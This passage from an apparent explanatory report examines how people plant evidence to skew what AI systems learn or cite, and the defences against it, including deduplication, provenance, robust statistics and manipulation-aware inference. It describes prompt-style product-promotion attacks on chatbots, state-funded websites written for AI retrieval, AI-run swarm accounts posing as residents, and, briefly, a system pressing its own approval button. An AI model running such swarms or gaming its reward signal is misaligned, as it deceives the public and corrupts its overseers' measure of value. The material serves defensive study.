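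More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so they got no trust unless they were seeds, like the ten blogs. This matters little for search, because such sites rank low anyway. It would matter more for a system estimating what the town's residents want, since a blogger's wishes count as much as an editor's.

### Google's changes and how spammers adapted

Spammers filled blog comments with links, so in 2005 Google and other search companies introduced "nofollow", a tag marking links that search engines should not count when ranking pages. Companies then paid website owners for links that looked ordinary. Others built content farms, which publish thousands of cheap articles to match common searches. Google's Panda update in 2011 lowered the ranking of such sites, and its Penguin update in 2012 did the same to sites that relied on artificial links.

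Penguin created a new opportunity for sabotage, because anyone could buy obviously bad links that pointed to a rival's site. Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 changed Penguin so that it mostly ignored bad links instead of penalising the whole site they pointed to. The same problem could arise in value learning. If a learner marked down any position that attracted obvious fakes, the delivery company could plant obvious fakes in support of the residents' position.

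Spammers also bought expired web addresses to inherit the links the previous owners had earned, and paid respected sites to host their pages. In 2024 Google announced policies against both practices, and against mass-produced pages that offer readers little, whether or not AI writes them.

### Better pages and higher rankings

Not all optimisation is spam. *Topical TrustRank*, a later paper on web spam, distinguishes people who rank higher by making high-quality pages from those who manipulate the features that search engines measure as a shortcut. A railway that publishes its timetable in plain text instead of a blurry photograph helps both its passengers and the search engine, while one that hides the names of a thousand towns in white text on a white background helps only its ranking. A reasonable test is whether the change would be worth making if search engines didn't exist.

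The test doesn't settle every case. Gyöngyi and colleagues point out that a group of sites may repeatedly link to each other because they have a useful relationship or only to improve their ranking, and that it is generally hard to tell which.

It is also less useful for value learning, because a better page isn't necessarily more representative. The delivery company could publish an accurate, well-written page on why shops need deliveries, while the residents have only a badly designed page that is years out of date. A search engine would be right to rank the company's page higher. But an AI system that used the ranking to estimate how many people want more traffic would be misled by the company's spending on web design.

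### Writing for chatbots

People now also optimise text so that chatbots will cite or recommend it, a practice called generative-engine optimisation. The name comes from a paper that Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues first posted in 2023. They rewrote web pages and measured how prominently each one featured in an AI-written answer. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while stuffing it with keywords, an old search trick, did little. Whether such changes pass the test depends on the page, because a relevant statistic helps readers but one added only to get the page cited may not.

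In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju added a computer-generated string of text to the product information for a fictitious coffee machine, which made a language model much more likely to recommend the machine first. The same year, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr showed that text on a web page could get the AI search engines Bing and Perplexity to promote one product over its competitors. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the answers whatever the others do, but the answers get worse for everyone if all of them do it. The residents in the traffic example, who exaggerated because others did, faced similar pressure.

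These experiments used models that companies have since replaced. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a more recent study, which examined 106,758 citations in AI answers rather than deliberate attacks. Of the cited pages, 25.4% disclosed affiliate or paid ties. (An affiliate site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something.) That figure misses any ties the pages didn't disclose. But commercial ties don't show that a page is misleading, or that anyone wrote it for a chatbot. GetCited also sells article placements, so it benefits if companies believe that such pages influence AI answers.

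All this evidence is about which products chatbots recommend and which pages they cite, not about what they take buyers to value.

### A contract for "GPT framing"

The best-documented paid campaign is political. Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025 under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to disclose it. According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025), the public relations firm Havas hired Clock Tower X on behalf of Israel, under a $6 million contract that ran to the end of 2025.

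Responsible Statecraft quotes the contract as promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* quotes nearly the same words from the contract the firm submitted to the Justice Department, along with a commitment to monthly search-engine optimisation. The evidence that this campaign targeted chatbots is therefore much more direct than the evidence that the Pravda network did, although it comes from press quotations of the contract.

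The firm's later filing is less specific. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) described its work as support for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, and listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each for "Digital Advertising". The firm didn't mention GPT or say how much of the $31.5 million, if any, would go towards influencing chatbots.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a simulated AI platform and tested whether it would draw on the campaign's pages. Market Brew found that the platform favoured solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation. The campaign team created nine websites along these lines, including one that highlights Israel's "ongoing commitment to peace and coexistence". That phrase is at least partly a claim about values, though most of the material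 reported so far concerns political facts and how to present them.

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites, but declined to publish any data. When Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. However, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) cites a July investigation by the news outlet Drop Site, which found that several chatbots, particularly Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, had absorbed material from the sites. The two findings are compatible, because Axios described a single search on a different chatbot. Responsible Statecraft says the chatbots were "trained" on the sites, but a chatbot could give much the same reply by looking up a site when it answered.

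A second firm, Piro, has received $900,000 from the Israeli government. Piro created the Hanover Institute, which looks like an American think tank and published more than 100 reports within weeks of its launch in August 2026. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the reports as AI-written and apparently designed for chatbots. The agreement for this work, which Piro submitted to the Justice Department, doesn't explicitly mention influencing AI. Co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the aim is to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record, but Responsible Statecraft reports that he has also advertised the firm's ability to shape what chatbots say.

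Some of the institute's reports contradict Israeli government claims. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, a theory Israel's prime minister has promoted. This may be honest research, or it may work as a honey pot, with the more independent reports making the rest look credible. Another report asks whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral and cites a poll in which 47% of Israeli Jews said it was. The poll may well be accurate, but a learner that relied on this report would still be manipulated by selection, because it would get Israeli Jews' opinion of their own army and nothing from Palestinians.

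Both firms disclose whom they work for. The Washington Examiner found statements on all of Clock Tower X's sites that they operate on behalf of Israel, and the Hanover Institute has a small disclaimer at the bottom of its page. A reader who gets the same argument from a chatbot instead of the site may not see the disclosure because, according to Responsible Statecraft, chatbots frequently cite Clock Tower X's sites without identifying them as part of an influence operation.

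### How far the comparison holds

The comparison works well for chatbots that search the web, since their retrieval layer is itself a search engine, but less well for training. Developers of these chatbots can use many of the same defences as search engines, and a developer that discovered nine planted websites could block them from retrieval that day.

A search company gets evidence from outside the web pages it ranks, including users' complaints and clicks. If people open the first result and immediately return to try the second, the first was probably a poor answer. Once staff identify a spam page, the search engine can drop it from its index, although Gyöngyi and colleagues describe finding such pages as slow and very expensive.

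Even this check has limits. In February 2011 the New York Times reported that thousands of links on unrelated websites had helped the American department store J.C. Penney reach the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". The store denied any part in placing the links. Google demoted it manually, and within about two hours it fell from first to 71st in a search for Samsonite luggage. But the store had already held its high rankings for months, including the Christmas season. People who searched for dresses found a shop that sold dresses, so their clicks gave Google little reason to suspect manipulation.

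An AI system that learns about values could have this trouble with almost all its conclusions. If it overestimates how many residents want more traffic, a resident who dislikes its advice can't tell whether it has misjudged her neighbours or she is in the minority. A thumbs-up doesn't establish that an answer is right about other people either, and users can manipulate those ratings too, as Hillel and colleagues demonstrated. A survey of randomly chosen residents would be a better outside check, but it is slow and covers only the questions someone thought to ask, whereas a system can collect millions of clicks without anyone designing a questionnaire.

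The learner has one advantage over a search engine, which is that manipulators get slower and less clear feedback. A spammer can change a page, see within days whether its rank has improved, and try again. Someone who plants text for the training layer may have to wait months for the next model, and even then can't easily tell which text made the difference. Market Brew's simulated platform shows how a campaign can practise without waiting for the real system, though its test concerned retrieval. A well-funded campaign could rehearse for the training layer by training a small open model, as researchers do.

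The same delay makes mistakes harder to undo. A search company can delete a page's entry from its index, but a model's weights have no such entry. Retraining without the planted text is expensive, and the developer can do it only if they can find the text. Further training can offset the effect more cheaply, as Liu and colleagues found with their partisan models, but they had already chosen the balance they wanted. To correct a model on the town's traffic in the same way, its developer would first have to know what the residents want.

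## Filtering planted evidence and checking its source

Keeping planted text out of the training data is easier than undoing its effect on a finished model. Developers already clean that data heavily, but mainly to make models more capable. Some of their methods also catch manipulation, while others make it harder to tell what people want.

### Removing copies

Deduplication is the obvious defence against anyone who floods the record with copies. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, describe two methods. One looks for any run of at least 50 tokens that appears in two documents and cuts it from one of them. The other, MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and estimates:

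overlap = sequences found in both documents ÷ sequences found in either document

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash compares short signatures computed from the sequences. With Lee and colleagues' settings, its chance of picking out a pair is 1 − (1 − overlap²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99.5% at an overlap of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and less than 2% at 0.6. A slower check then compares the two texts token by token and confirms the match if they are more than 80% the same.

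"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" reports that 3% of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates, as were almost 14% of those in a collection of news articles, although the developers of both had already removed some copies. One sentence about wedding designs appeared more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on the data without the duplicates recited memorised text about a tenth as often.

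Small edits can defeat both methods. Suppose the delivery company publishes a 300-word post calling for more traffic, and a second version with every tenth word changed. Most changed words alter five sequences, so only about half the sequences stay the same and the overlap falls to about a third. MinHash then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of picking out the pair. The slower check would detect the copy, because 90% of the words are the same, but Lee and colleagues run it only on pairs that MinHash has picked out. The other method also misses the copy, because the two versions never share a run of 50 tokens.

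Such copies still reinforce each other in training. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, hid ten copies of each of 100 short passages in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then tried to tell from the model's predictions which passages it had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is always right, they scored 0.90 with exact copies, 0.87 when each copy had about four of its 100 tokens changed, and 0.59 when the passage appeared only once. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that copies with a tenth of their text altered keep 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies. These experiments measured memorisation rather than changes in a model's answers.

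Developers can catch reworded copies by comparing meanings. Another model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists, and the developer keeps one document from each close group. *DecomposeRL* (2026) adds this step because MinHash misses paraphrased claims. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) combined this method with MinHash and removed about 80% of a collection of web pages about manufacturing. The method has a serious drawback for value learning. If 900 residents independently write that they want less traffic, the developer may keep only a few of their letters because they mean much the same thing.

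Developers also have reasons to leave copies in, or to put them back. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing duplicates across 96 snapshots of Common Crawl deleted up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots but barely improved the resulting model. FineWeb's developers chose to deduplicate each snapshot separately, so a page can survive once in every snapshot. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that 45% of the documents in one such partly deduplicated dataset could still be removed as duplicates, and that leftover duplicates in its own data didn't seem to cause harm.

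*FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one page from each group of near-duplicates but recommends repeating some of the kept pages up to ten times in training. It found that pages with no copies and pages with huge numbers of copies were usually of lower quality, so it gives the most weight to pages copied a moderate number of times. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection in European Portuguese, gives more weight to pages with more copies, up to a cap meant to limit spam. Under either scheme, a campaign that produced a moderate number of copies could gain more influence than one that published a single page.

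### Counting independent sources

A learner could count sources instead of documents, so that a company with a thousand pages counts only once. But it is hard to define a source. Pravda's 150 or so websites would count as about 150 sources by web address but as one by owner. Counting by address would also miss most of the Chinese state text, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

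*Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, presents a method for working out which sources have copied from which, based on their content. In its example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Only one database is entirely right, and two of the others have copied from one that contains mistakes. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. Ignoring the copiers reduces the errors to one, and also giving more weight to accurate databases removes the last error.

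The method detects copying mainly from shared mistakes, because independent databases can easily agree on a right answer but rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. By Dong and colleagues' formula, each correct answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, while each shared mistake multiplies them by about 40.

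Shared opinions don't reveal copying the way shared mistakes do. Two residents who both want less traffic haven't made a mistake, and their agreement is what the learner is trying to measure. The learner can still look for shared factual errors, such as two letters that give the same wrong name for a street, but a careful campaign would avoid those. Looking for copiers is also slow. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can make finding the right answers ten to a hundred times slower, even with neatly structured data.

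Some communities have very few sources to count. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Removing copied or sponsored text from such a collection could leave almost nothing, and a Bible translation is weak evidence of what the language's speakers want.

### Provenance and older text

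A provenance record shows where a document came from. For example, a newspaper can attach a digital signature that only it can produce, so anyone can check that the article is the newspaper's and that nobody has altered it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) consider stronger provenance one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive.

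A signature would expose an article forged under the newspaper's name, but it wouldn't reveal who paid for a genuine article or whether the writer believed it. Most of the record is also unsigned. If a learner ignores the unsigned text, or relies on sites that an expert has approved, as TrustRank does, most of its evidence will come from organisations.

Another option is to prefer text from before anyone had a reason to mislead AI systems. Common Crawl's snapshots help identify such text because a snapshot's date is much harder to fake than the date printed on a page. A company can backdate a blog post to 2013, but it would have to tamper with the archive to get the post into a snapshot from that year.

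Old text has its own distortions, though. Chinese newspapers were printing scripted articles in 2012, and companies were already buying links and reviews. A learner that used only text from before 2015 would also miss later changes of mind, opinions about anything new, and the views of people who were too young to write or had no internet access at the time.

Ordinary cleaning also weakens this defence. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* describes a team that kept the most recently collected copy of each page, so under 20% of pages collected around 2020 survived. If someone republishes an old page with one sentence changed, this rule could delete the original and keep the altered version.

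### Medians and breakdown points

Robust statistical methods are designed to limit the damage from bad data without identifying which items are bad. Suppose 90 residents rate how much traffic they want on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten choose 3, twenty choose 4, thirty choose 5, twenty choose 6 and ten choose 7, so the average is 5. The delivery company then adds invented residents who all choose 10.

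| Planted ratings | Share of all ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 5.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 36% | 6.8 | 6 |
| 91 | just over 50% | 7.5 | 10 |

Ten planted ratings move the mean by half a point but don't change the median. Once the planted ratings outnumber the genuine ones, the company can set the median to any rating it chooses, and the median is then further from the truth than the mean.

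The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median and practically zero for the mean, because a single extreme number can move the mean any distance on a scale with no upper limit. The fixed scale of 0 to 10 prevents this, but corrupted data that consistently leans one way can still shift the mean.

A high breakdown point is less reassuring when people disagree sharply. Suppose 46 residents choose a rating of 2 and 44 choose 8. The median is 2, but three planted ratings of 8 move it to 8. The same three ratings move the mean only from 4.9 to 5.0. The median resists extreme values well, but many questions about values divide people into two camps, and when the split is nearly even, a few planted ratings can move the median from one camp's answer to the other's.

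When more than half the data is planted, a learner can't tell from the data alone which group is genuine. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) offers two solutions. The learner can return a short list of answers, one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth, or it can use a few verified items to produce a single answer. For instance, a third of the posts about the town's traffic might average 3, a third 7 and a third 10. If five residents whom the town has checked in person average 3.4, the learner should choose 3.

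*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods could produce only inaccurate lists, which made the final answer inaccurate too, and aims to improve them. In both cases, the guarantee with verified items assumes that they come from the same population as the genuine data. This assumption may not hold when items are verified through identity checks, because people who agree to a check may differ from those who don't.

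### Fake identities and proof of personhood

The median protects against exaggeration only if each party has one vote. In the earlier example, the residents wanted a traffic level of 2, the shopkeepers 7 and the delivery company 8, and the median was 7. If the company invents two more parties that also want 8, the median becomes 8. Any rule that responds to the number of supporters has this weakness, because a fake supporter has the same effect on the result as a real one.

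Conitzer, in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that if a voting rule treats all options alike and never rewards anyone for voting twice or staying at home, it must either choose an option at random or draw two options at random and pick the one that every voter prefers. If the voters disagree about those two, it flips a coin. In a town where 999 people want less traffic and one wants more, such a rule would do no better than a coin flip. Bonifacio and Fioravanti, in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, find that when voters may rank the options in any order, no rule that avoids chance can give the same protection and treat all options alike.

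A less demanding aim is to make fake identities harder to create. In *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) assume that tools such as CAPTCHAs can limit fakes without eliminating them, and look for statistical ways to judge whether the outcome is still correct. The sign-ins in Washington State pass a rough version of such a test, because the opponents' lead was much larger than the number of suspicious names.

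Counting people accurately requires someone to certify who is a person. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority, one participant can in practice always pose as many. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* classified 90 papers on the problem and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes tools that let people prove they are real without giving up their privacy. If each person could get only one credential per docket, nobody could submit millions of comments alone. Credentials would have much less effect on paid campaigns. Most reviewers in the Amazon Facebook groups were presumably real people, who would have passed the check and still written whatever the seller wanted. People could also rent out their credentials, and credentials can't be added to text already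 in the record.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can take over verified accounts. Requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people post anonymously after verification, re-verifying them periodically, and charging a small subscription. The fee discourages people from running thousands of accounts, but it also discourages poor people from taking part.

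### Detecting coordinated accounts

Platforms can also look for accounts that behave too much alike. Suppose two accounts each post once a day at a random minute. The chance that they post in the same minute three days running is about one in three billion, so accounts that do this repeatedly are probably run by the same person or group. But real people don't post at random. A football result or a police shooting can make thousands of strangers post at once, so a detector has to allow for such events.

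Copied text and synchronised posting gave away many older bots. Schroeder and colleagues argue that "AI swarms" will be harder to find. These are groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a common goal with little human supervision. Each account has a lasting identity and a memory of its posts. One might pose as a retired bus driver and complain about parking for six months before mentioning deliveries, while another posts jokes at night and uses local slang. The accounts can respond to real people and drop messages that don't work. Their owner could also train them to imitate the timing of grassroots campaigns, which often come in sudden bursts.

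Much of this is prediction, and Schroeder and colleagues don't report tests of detectors against such swarms. But the reasoning is sound, because a detector that relies on similarity will fail once producing variety takes almost no effort. They recommend constant monitoring, outside audits and testing detectors on simulated swarms, and expect these measures to raise attackers' costs without stopping every attack. They also point out that platforms may not want to search thoroughly for fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising.

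In a human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This is less reassuring about AI systems than about voters, because a learner that trains on every public post takes in even the ones that almost nobody read.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

If planted text gets through the filters, investigators can try to trace it from a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages in the output that also appear word for word in the model's training data. The tool uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so searching four trillion positions takes only about 42 comparisons.

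Changing a few words weakens this method as well. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival's because every new name interrupted the match.

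Prose may give different results, but a bigger problem for tracing values is that a model trained on 250 posts in favour of traffic might answer that "most people here want wider roads" without repeating any phrase from them. Matching text also doesn't prove influence, since the model might have given the same answer without that document. Outsiders can use the tool only on models whose training data is open, which excludes most commercial ones. The tool is therefore more useful for finding the source of a distinctive slogan than for explaining why a model misjudges what a town's residents want.

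### Advocacy or manipulation?

Every filter needs a rule about which influence is legitimate, and choosing that rule is a value judgement. Schroeder and colleagues try to avoid the problem by checking whether accounts are authentic and independent, so that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. This is a sensible way to catch bots, but charities, churches, unions and civil-rights groups also organise people to speak together, often because no member would get a hearing alone. A rule that rewards independence therefore favours people who can get a hearing without organising.

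Suppose a church asks its members to oppose Sunday deliveries, and 400 of them sign the same letter. A delivery company has a language model write 400 different letters from invented residents. Deduplication reduces the church members' letters to one and keeps all 400 fake ones.

Minorities are especially likely to have genuine evidence filtered out, because people who share a faith, a dialect or a grievance often use the same phrases, and those writing in a second language may rely on a template or a chatbot. If 1,000 letters include 100 fakes, 800 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, a filter might remove 90 of the fakes, 16 of the majority's letters and 40 of the minority's. The filter looks accurate because it removes only 6% of the genuine letters, but the minority's share of genuine letters falls from 11% to 7%. Robust statistics can have a similar effect without deleting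 anything, since ten residents who sincerely want a traffic level of 10 affect the median no more than ten planted ratings of 10 do.

The most promising tests for planted evidence check whether the material has a hidden sponsor, whether its supposed speakers exist, and whether it is aimed at the AI system learning from it instead of at human readers. The table shows how these tests apply to several cases.

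| Case | Hidden sponsor | False identity | Aimed at the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broadband industry's invented comments to the FCC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refunded five-star reviews on Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Clock Tower X's websites for Israel | No | No | Yes |
| An employer that settles strong claims | No | No | No |
| A dissident with a pen name and secret foreign funding | Yes | Yes | No |
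| Passages planted to detect copyright infringement | No | No | Yes |

The first four cases can all distort a record, but no single test catches more than two of them. The employer passes all three tests, and a filter for false statements wouldn't catch him either, because every remaining ruling is genuine. Many people would defend the last two cases, but each fails at least one test.

Requiring sponsors to identify themselves works best where a law forces them to register, as it did with Clock Tower X. It is much riskier where a government punishes people who fund its critics. Disclosure also has to reach the learner, but a notice at the bottom of a web page can easily disappear when a developer extracts the text.

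The test of intent seems closest to the definition of planted evidence, but intent is hard to establish without something like Clock Tower X's contract. Some harmless material also fails the test. Shilov and colleagues designed their near-identical passages as "copyright traps", which an author can hide on a web page so that readers never see them. If a model later recognises the passages, the author has evidence that a developer used her work without permission. Writing that followed Gwern's advice to write for language models would also fail, even if it was sincere, but scripted news in China would pass.

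False identity is the strongest reason to remove a document. An invented resident has no wishes to count, and a learner can exclude her without taking a position on traffic. The rule should still allow real people to use pseudonyms, as the dissident does, and an anonymous proof of personhood would help distinguish them from invented people. Hidden sponsorship and writing to influence the learner are better reasons to label a document or give it less weight, because honest people sometimes do both.

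Whoever applies these rules may have an interest in the outcome. A government could classify its opponents as a coordinated campaign, and a developer might be lenient with its advertisers. Campaigners can also use the filter against their rivals. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to file false reports against legitimate opponents, and the delivery company could do the same to the residents. To help expose mistakes, Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to say promptly when they have flagged an account. Residents also need to know the rule behind a decision to contest it properly, but publishing the rule would help the delivery company evade it.

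## Learning rules that expect manipulation

Some planted evidence will get past any filter, so a learner also needs a way to draw conclusions from a record that may contain it. Economists and computer scientists have developed several inference methods that allow for manipulation. Most of their work concerns credit scores, search rankings and welfare payments, and they have tested very little of it on inferring human values.

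### Signals as definitions and as evidence

Suppose a town tells its AI system to choose the traffic plan with the most endorsements. The endorsements then define what a good plan is, so if a delivery company buys a thousand of them, the system has made no mistake by its own standard and has no reason to check where they came from. If the system instead treats endorsements as evidence of what residents want, it has to consider everything that could have produced them. Residents may like the plan, the council may have reminded its supporters to write in, or somebody may have paid for the endorsements.

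The difference also affects a system's own incentives. If its designers define value as a person pressing a button, the system can create value by pressing the button itself. It has no such incentive if a press is only one sign of the person's approval, because it learns nothing about her by pressing the button.

The post-training of language models mixes the two approaches. Developers often fit a reward model to people's ratings, treating the ratings as evidence. They then train the main model to earn high scores from the reward model, treating those scores as the definition of a good answer. Any manipulation that has already affected the reward model becomes part of the main model's training goal.

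### What 100 endorsements are worth

Suppose a popular plan gets at least 100 endorsements half the time, and an unpopular one does so only once in 200 times. A learner starts with even odds on whether a new plan is popular, then sees it reach 100 endorsements. This result is 100 times as likely for a popular plan as for an unpopular one, so the learner is now 99% sure that residents like the plan.

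Now suppose that one plan in ten, popular or not, has a sponsor who makes sure that the endorsements arrive. The learner should use:

chance of 100 endorsements = chance of no sponsor × chance that they arrive anyway + chance of a sponsor

For a popular plan this is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, and for an unpopular one it is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1, about 0.105. The odds that the plan is popular fall from 100:1 to about 5:1, a probability of 84%. They fall further if sponsors mostly back unpopular plans, since a popular plan may not need their help. If 2% of popular plans and 30% of unpopular ones have a sponsor, the learner should be only 63% sure that the plan is popular.

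Collecting more endorsements hardly helps. If a sponsor could produce a million as easily as a hundred, an unpopular plan has at least a 10% chance of getting any number of endorsements, so the odds can never exceed 10 to 1. Evidence that would be hard for a sponsor to supply helps much more. Suppose the town phones ten of the signatories and all ten confirm that they signed. If a sponsor had invented them, this would happen only once in a thousand times, so the odds return to about 98 to 1. The calls would not help if the sponsor had recruited real people.

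The probabilities are hard to choose. A learner that assigns zero probability to a sponsor will never suspect one, whatever it sees, and nobody knows how to list every possible cause of everything people write. Too much suspicion is also harmful, because if there was no sponsor, a learner that allowed for one is less sure of a true conclusion than it should be. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment on markets in which people bet on future events and managers use the prices to make decisions. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the prices. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

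### Why a learner should underuse evidence that people can fake

The endorsement example assumed a fixed chance of a sponsor, but people have more reason to distort evidence the more a decision depends on it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) works out how much weight to give evidence when people respond this way.

In their model, each person has a natural action, which is what she would do if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, which determines how far she departs from it when there is something to gain. A designer, such as a bank or a search company, sees only the result:

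observed behaviour = natural action + m × w × gaming ability

Here w is the weight the designer gives to observed behaviour, and m measures how easily people can manipulate that behaviour. The designer estimates the natural action as w × observed behaviour plus a constant, and aims to minimise the average squared error. In value learning, the natural action would be the evidence a person would give if she had no reason to influence the learner.

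In this model, exaggeration does damage only when some people exaggerate more than others. If everybody exaggerates equally, the designer can choose the constant to cancel it. But if two groups both claim to want a traffic level of 8, one may really want 8 while the other wants 6 and has a publicist who inflates its claim. The more weight the learner gives to such claims, the more the publicist inflates them, and the more the differences between claims reflect publicity instead of what the groups want.

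Frankel and Kartik give an example in which people vary as much in gaming ability as in their natural actions, the two are unrelated, and m is 1. The table follows from their formulas.

| Weight on the evidence | Share of variation that reflects natural actions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.74 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

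A designer who studied people before anything depended on their behaviour would give the evidence a weight of 1, because it was then perfectly accurate. Once people changed their behaviour in response, the errors would be as large as if the designer had ignored the evidence and given everyone the same estimate. A more careful designer might collect new data and re-estimate the weight until it stopped changing, which in this example happens at 0.68. But the best weight is 0.59, which is lower than the data alone would justify.

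A weight of 0.68 best fits the data people produce when the rule uses 0.68, so reducing it slightly barely worsens the fit. The same reduction gives everyone less reason to game the rule, which makes the data more informative. At first this gain is larger than the loss of fit, so the designer should keep reducing the weight until a further reduction would lose as much as it gains.

Sticking to the lower weight is hard. When the weight is 0.59, people manipulate less, and a weight of 0.74 would best fit the data they produce. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26 if people's behavior stayed the same, but they would manipulate more, and the error would rise to 0.37. A developer could make this mistake without noticing, because ordinary retraining fits the weights to the latest data.

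Competition adds to the temptation. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals. No single bank can do much to reduce manipulation, since borrowers respond to what all the banks do. They suggest that governments might intervene in such markets. AI developers who learn from the same public web could face a similar problem, because one developer's restraint would do little to discourage people from planting text for the others.

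Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised. It considers only rules with a fixed weight and a constant. In slides about the paper (Frankel and Kartik, 2020), they say that more complicated rules would typically do better, though simple ones are easier to verify and commit to.

The result can also reverse if the designer wants to estimate gaming ability as well as natural actions. This matters for value learning because the same equation describes people who exaggerate more when they have more to gain. How hard people try to influence a learner might therefore help it estimate how strongly they feel. In the example above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to estimate, the designer should weight the data more heavily than repeated re-estimation would. But a learner would still have trouble distinguishing between a resident who can't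 sleep because of the noise and a company that expects a large profit.

### Strategic classification

In 2016, Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters studied yes-or-no decisions under the name "strategic classification". A designer announces a rule for sorting people into two groups, and people then change their features, with some effort or expense, to get into the better group.

For example, a town might recognise a campaign group as having real support if at least 50 people attend its meeting. Recognition is worth $200 to each group, and hiring someone to attend costs $10, so a group will hire up to 20 people. Any group with at least 30 real supporters can therefore pass. If the town raises the requirement to 70, only groups with at least 50 real supporters will pass, which is what the town originally wanted. But a group with 60 now has to hire ten people to get the recognition it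 deserves, and will fail if it is honest and refuses to do so.

The adjustment works because every group can add the same number of people. If instead a company can afford to hire 60 people and a residents' association can't afford to hire any, a requirement of 70 admits the company with ten real supporters and excludes the association with 69. Lowering the requirement to 50 would admit the association but make it even easier for the company to qualify. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the problem arises because people differ in their ability to manipulate.

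According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the 2016 work showed that no known algorithm can, in general, find even a nearly optimal rule in a manageable time. It also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation cost. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), notes that this method treats those costs as known and the same for everybody. In practice, somebody has to measure them, and they differ from person to person.

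### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured those costs and tested a rule based on them. They first described the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and later revised the analysis. The figures here come from the 2025 version unless otherwise stated.

The experiment imitated lending apps popular in Kenya, which base the size of a loan partly on how the borrower uses their phone. Borrowers try to influence these apps. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren and colleagues couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or intelligence.

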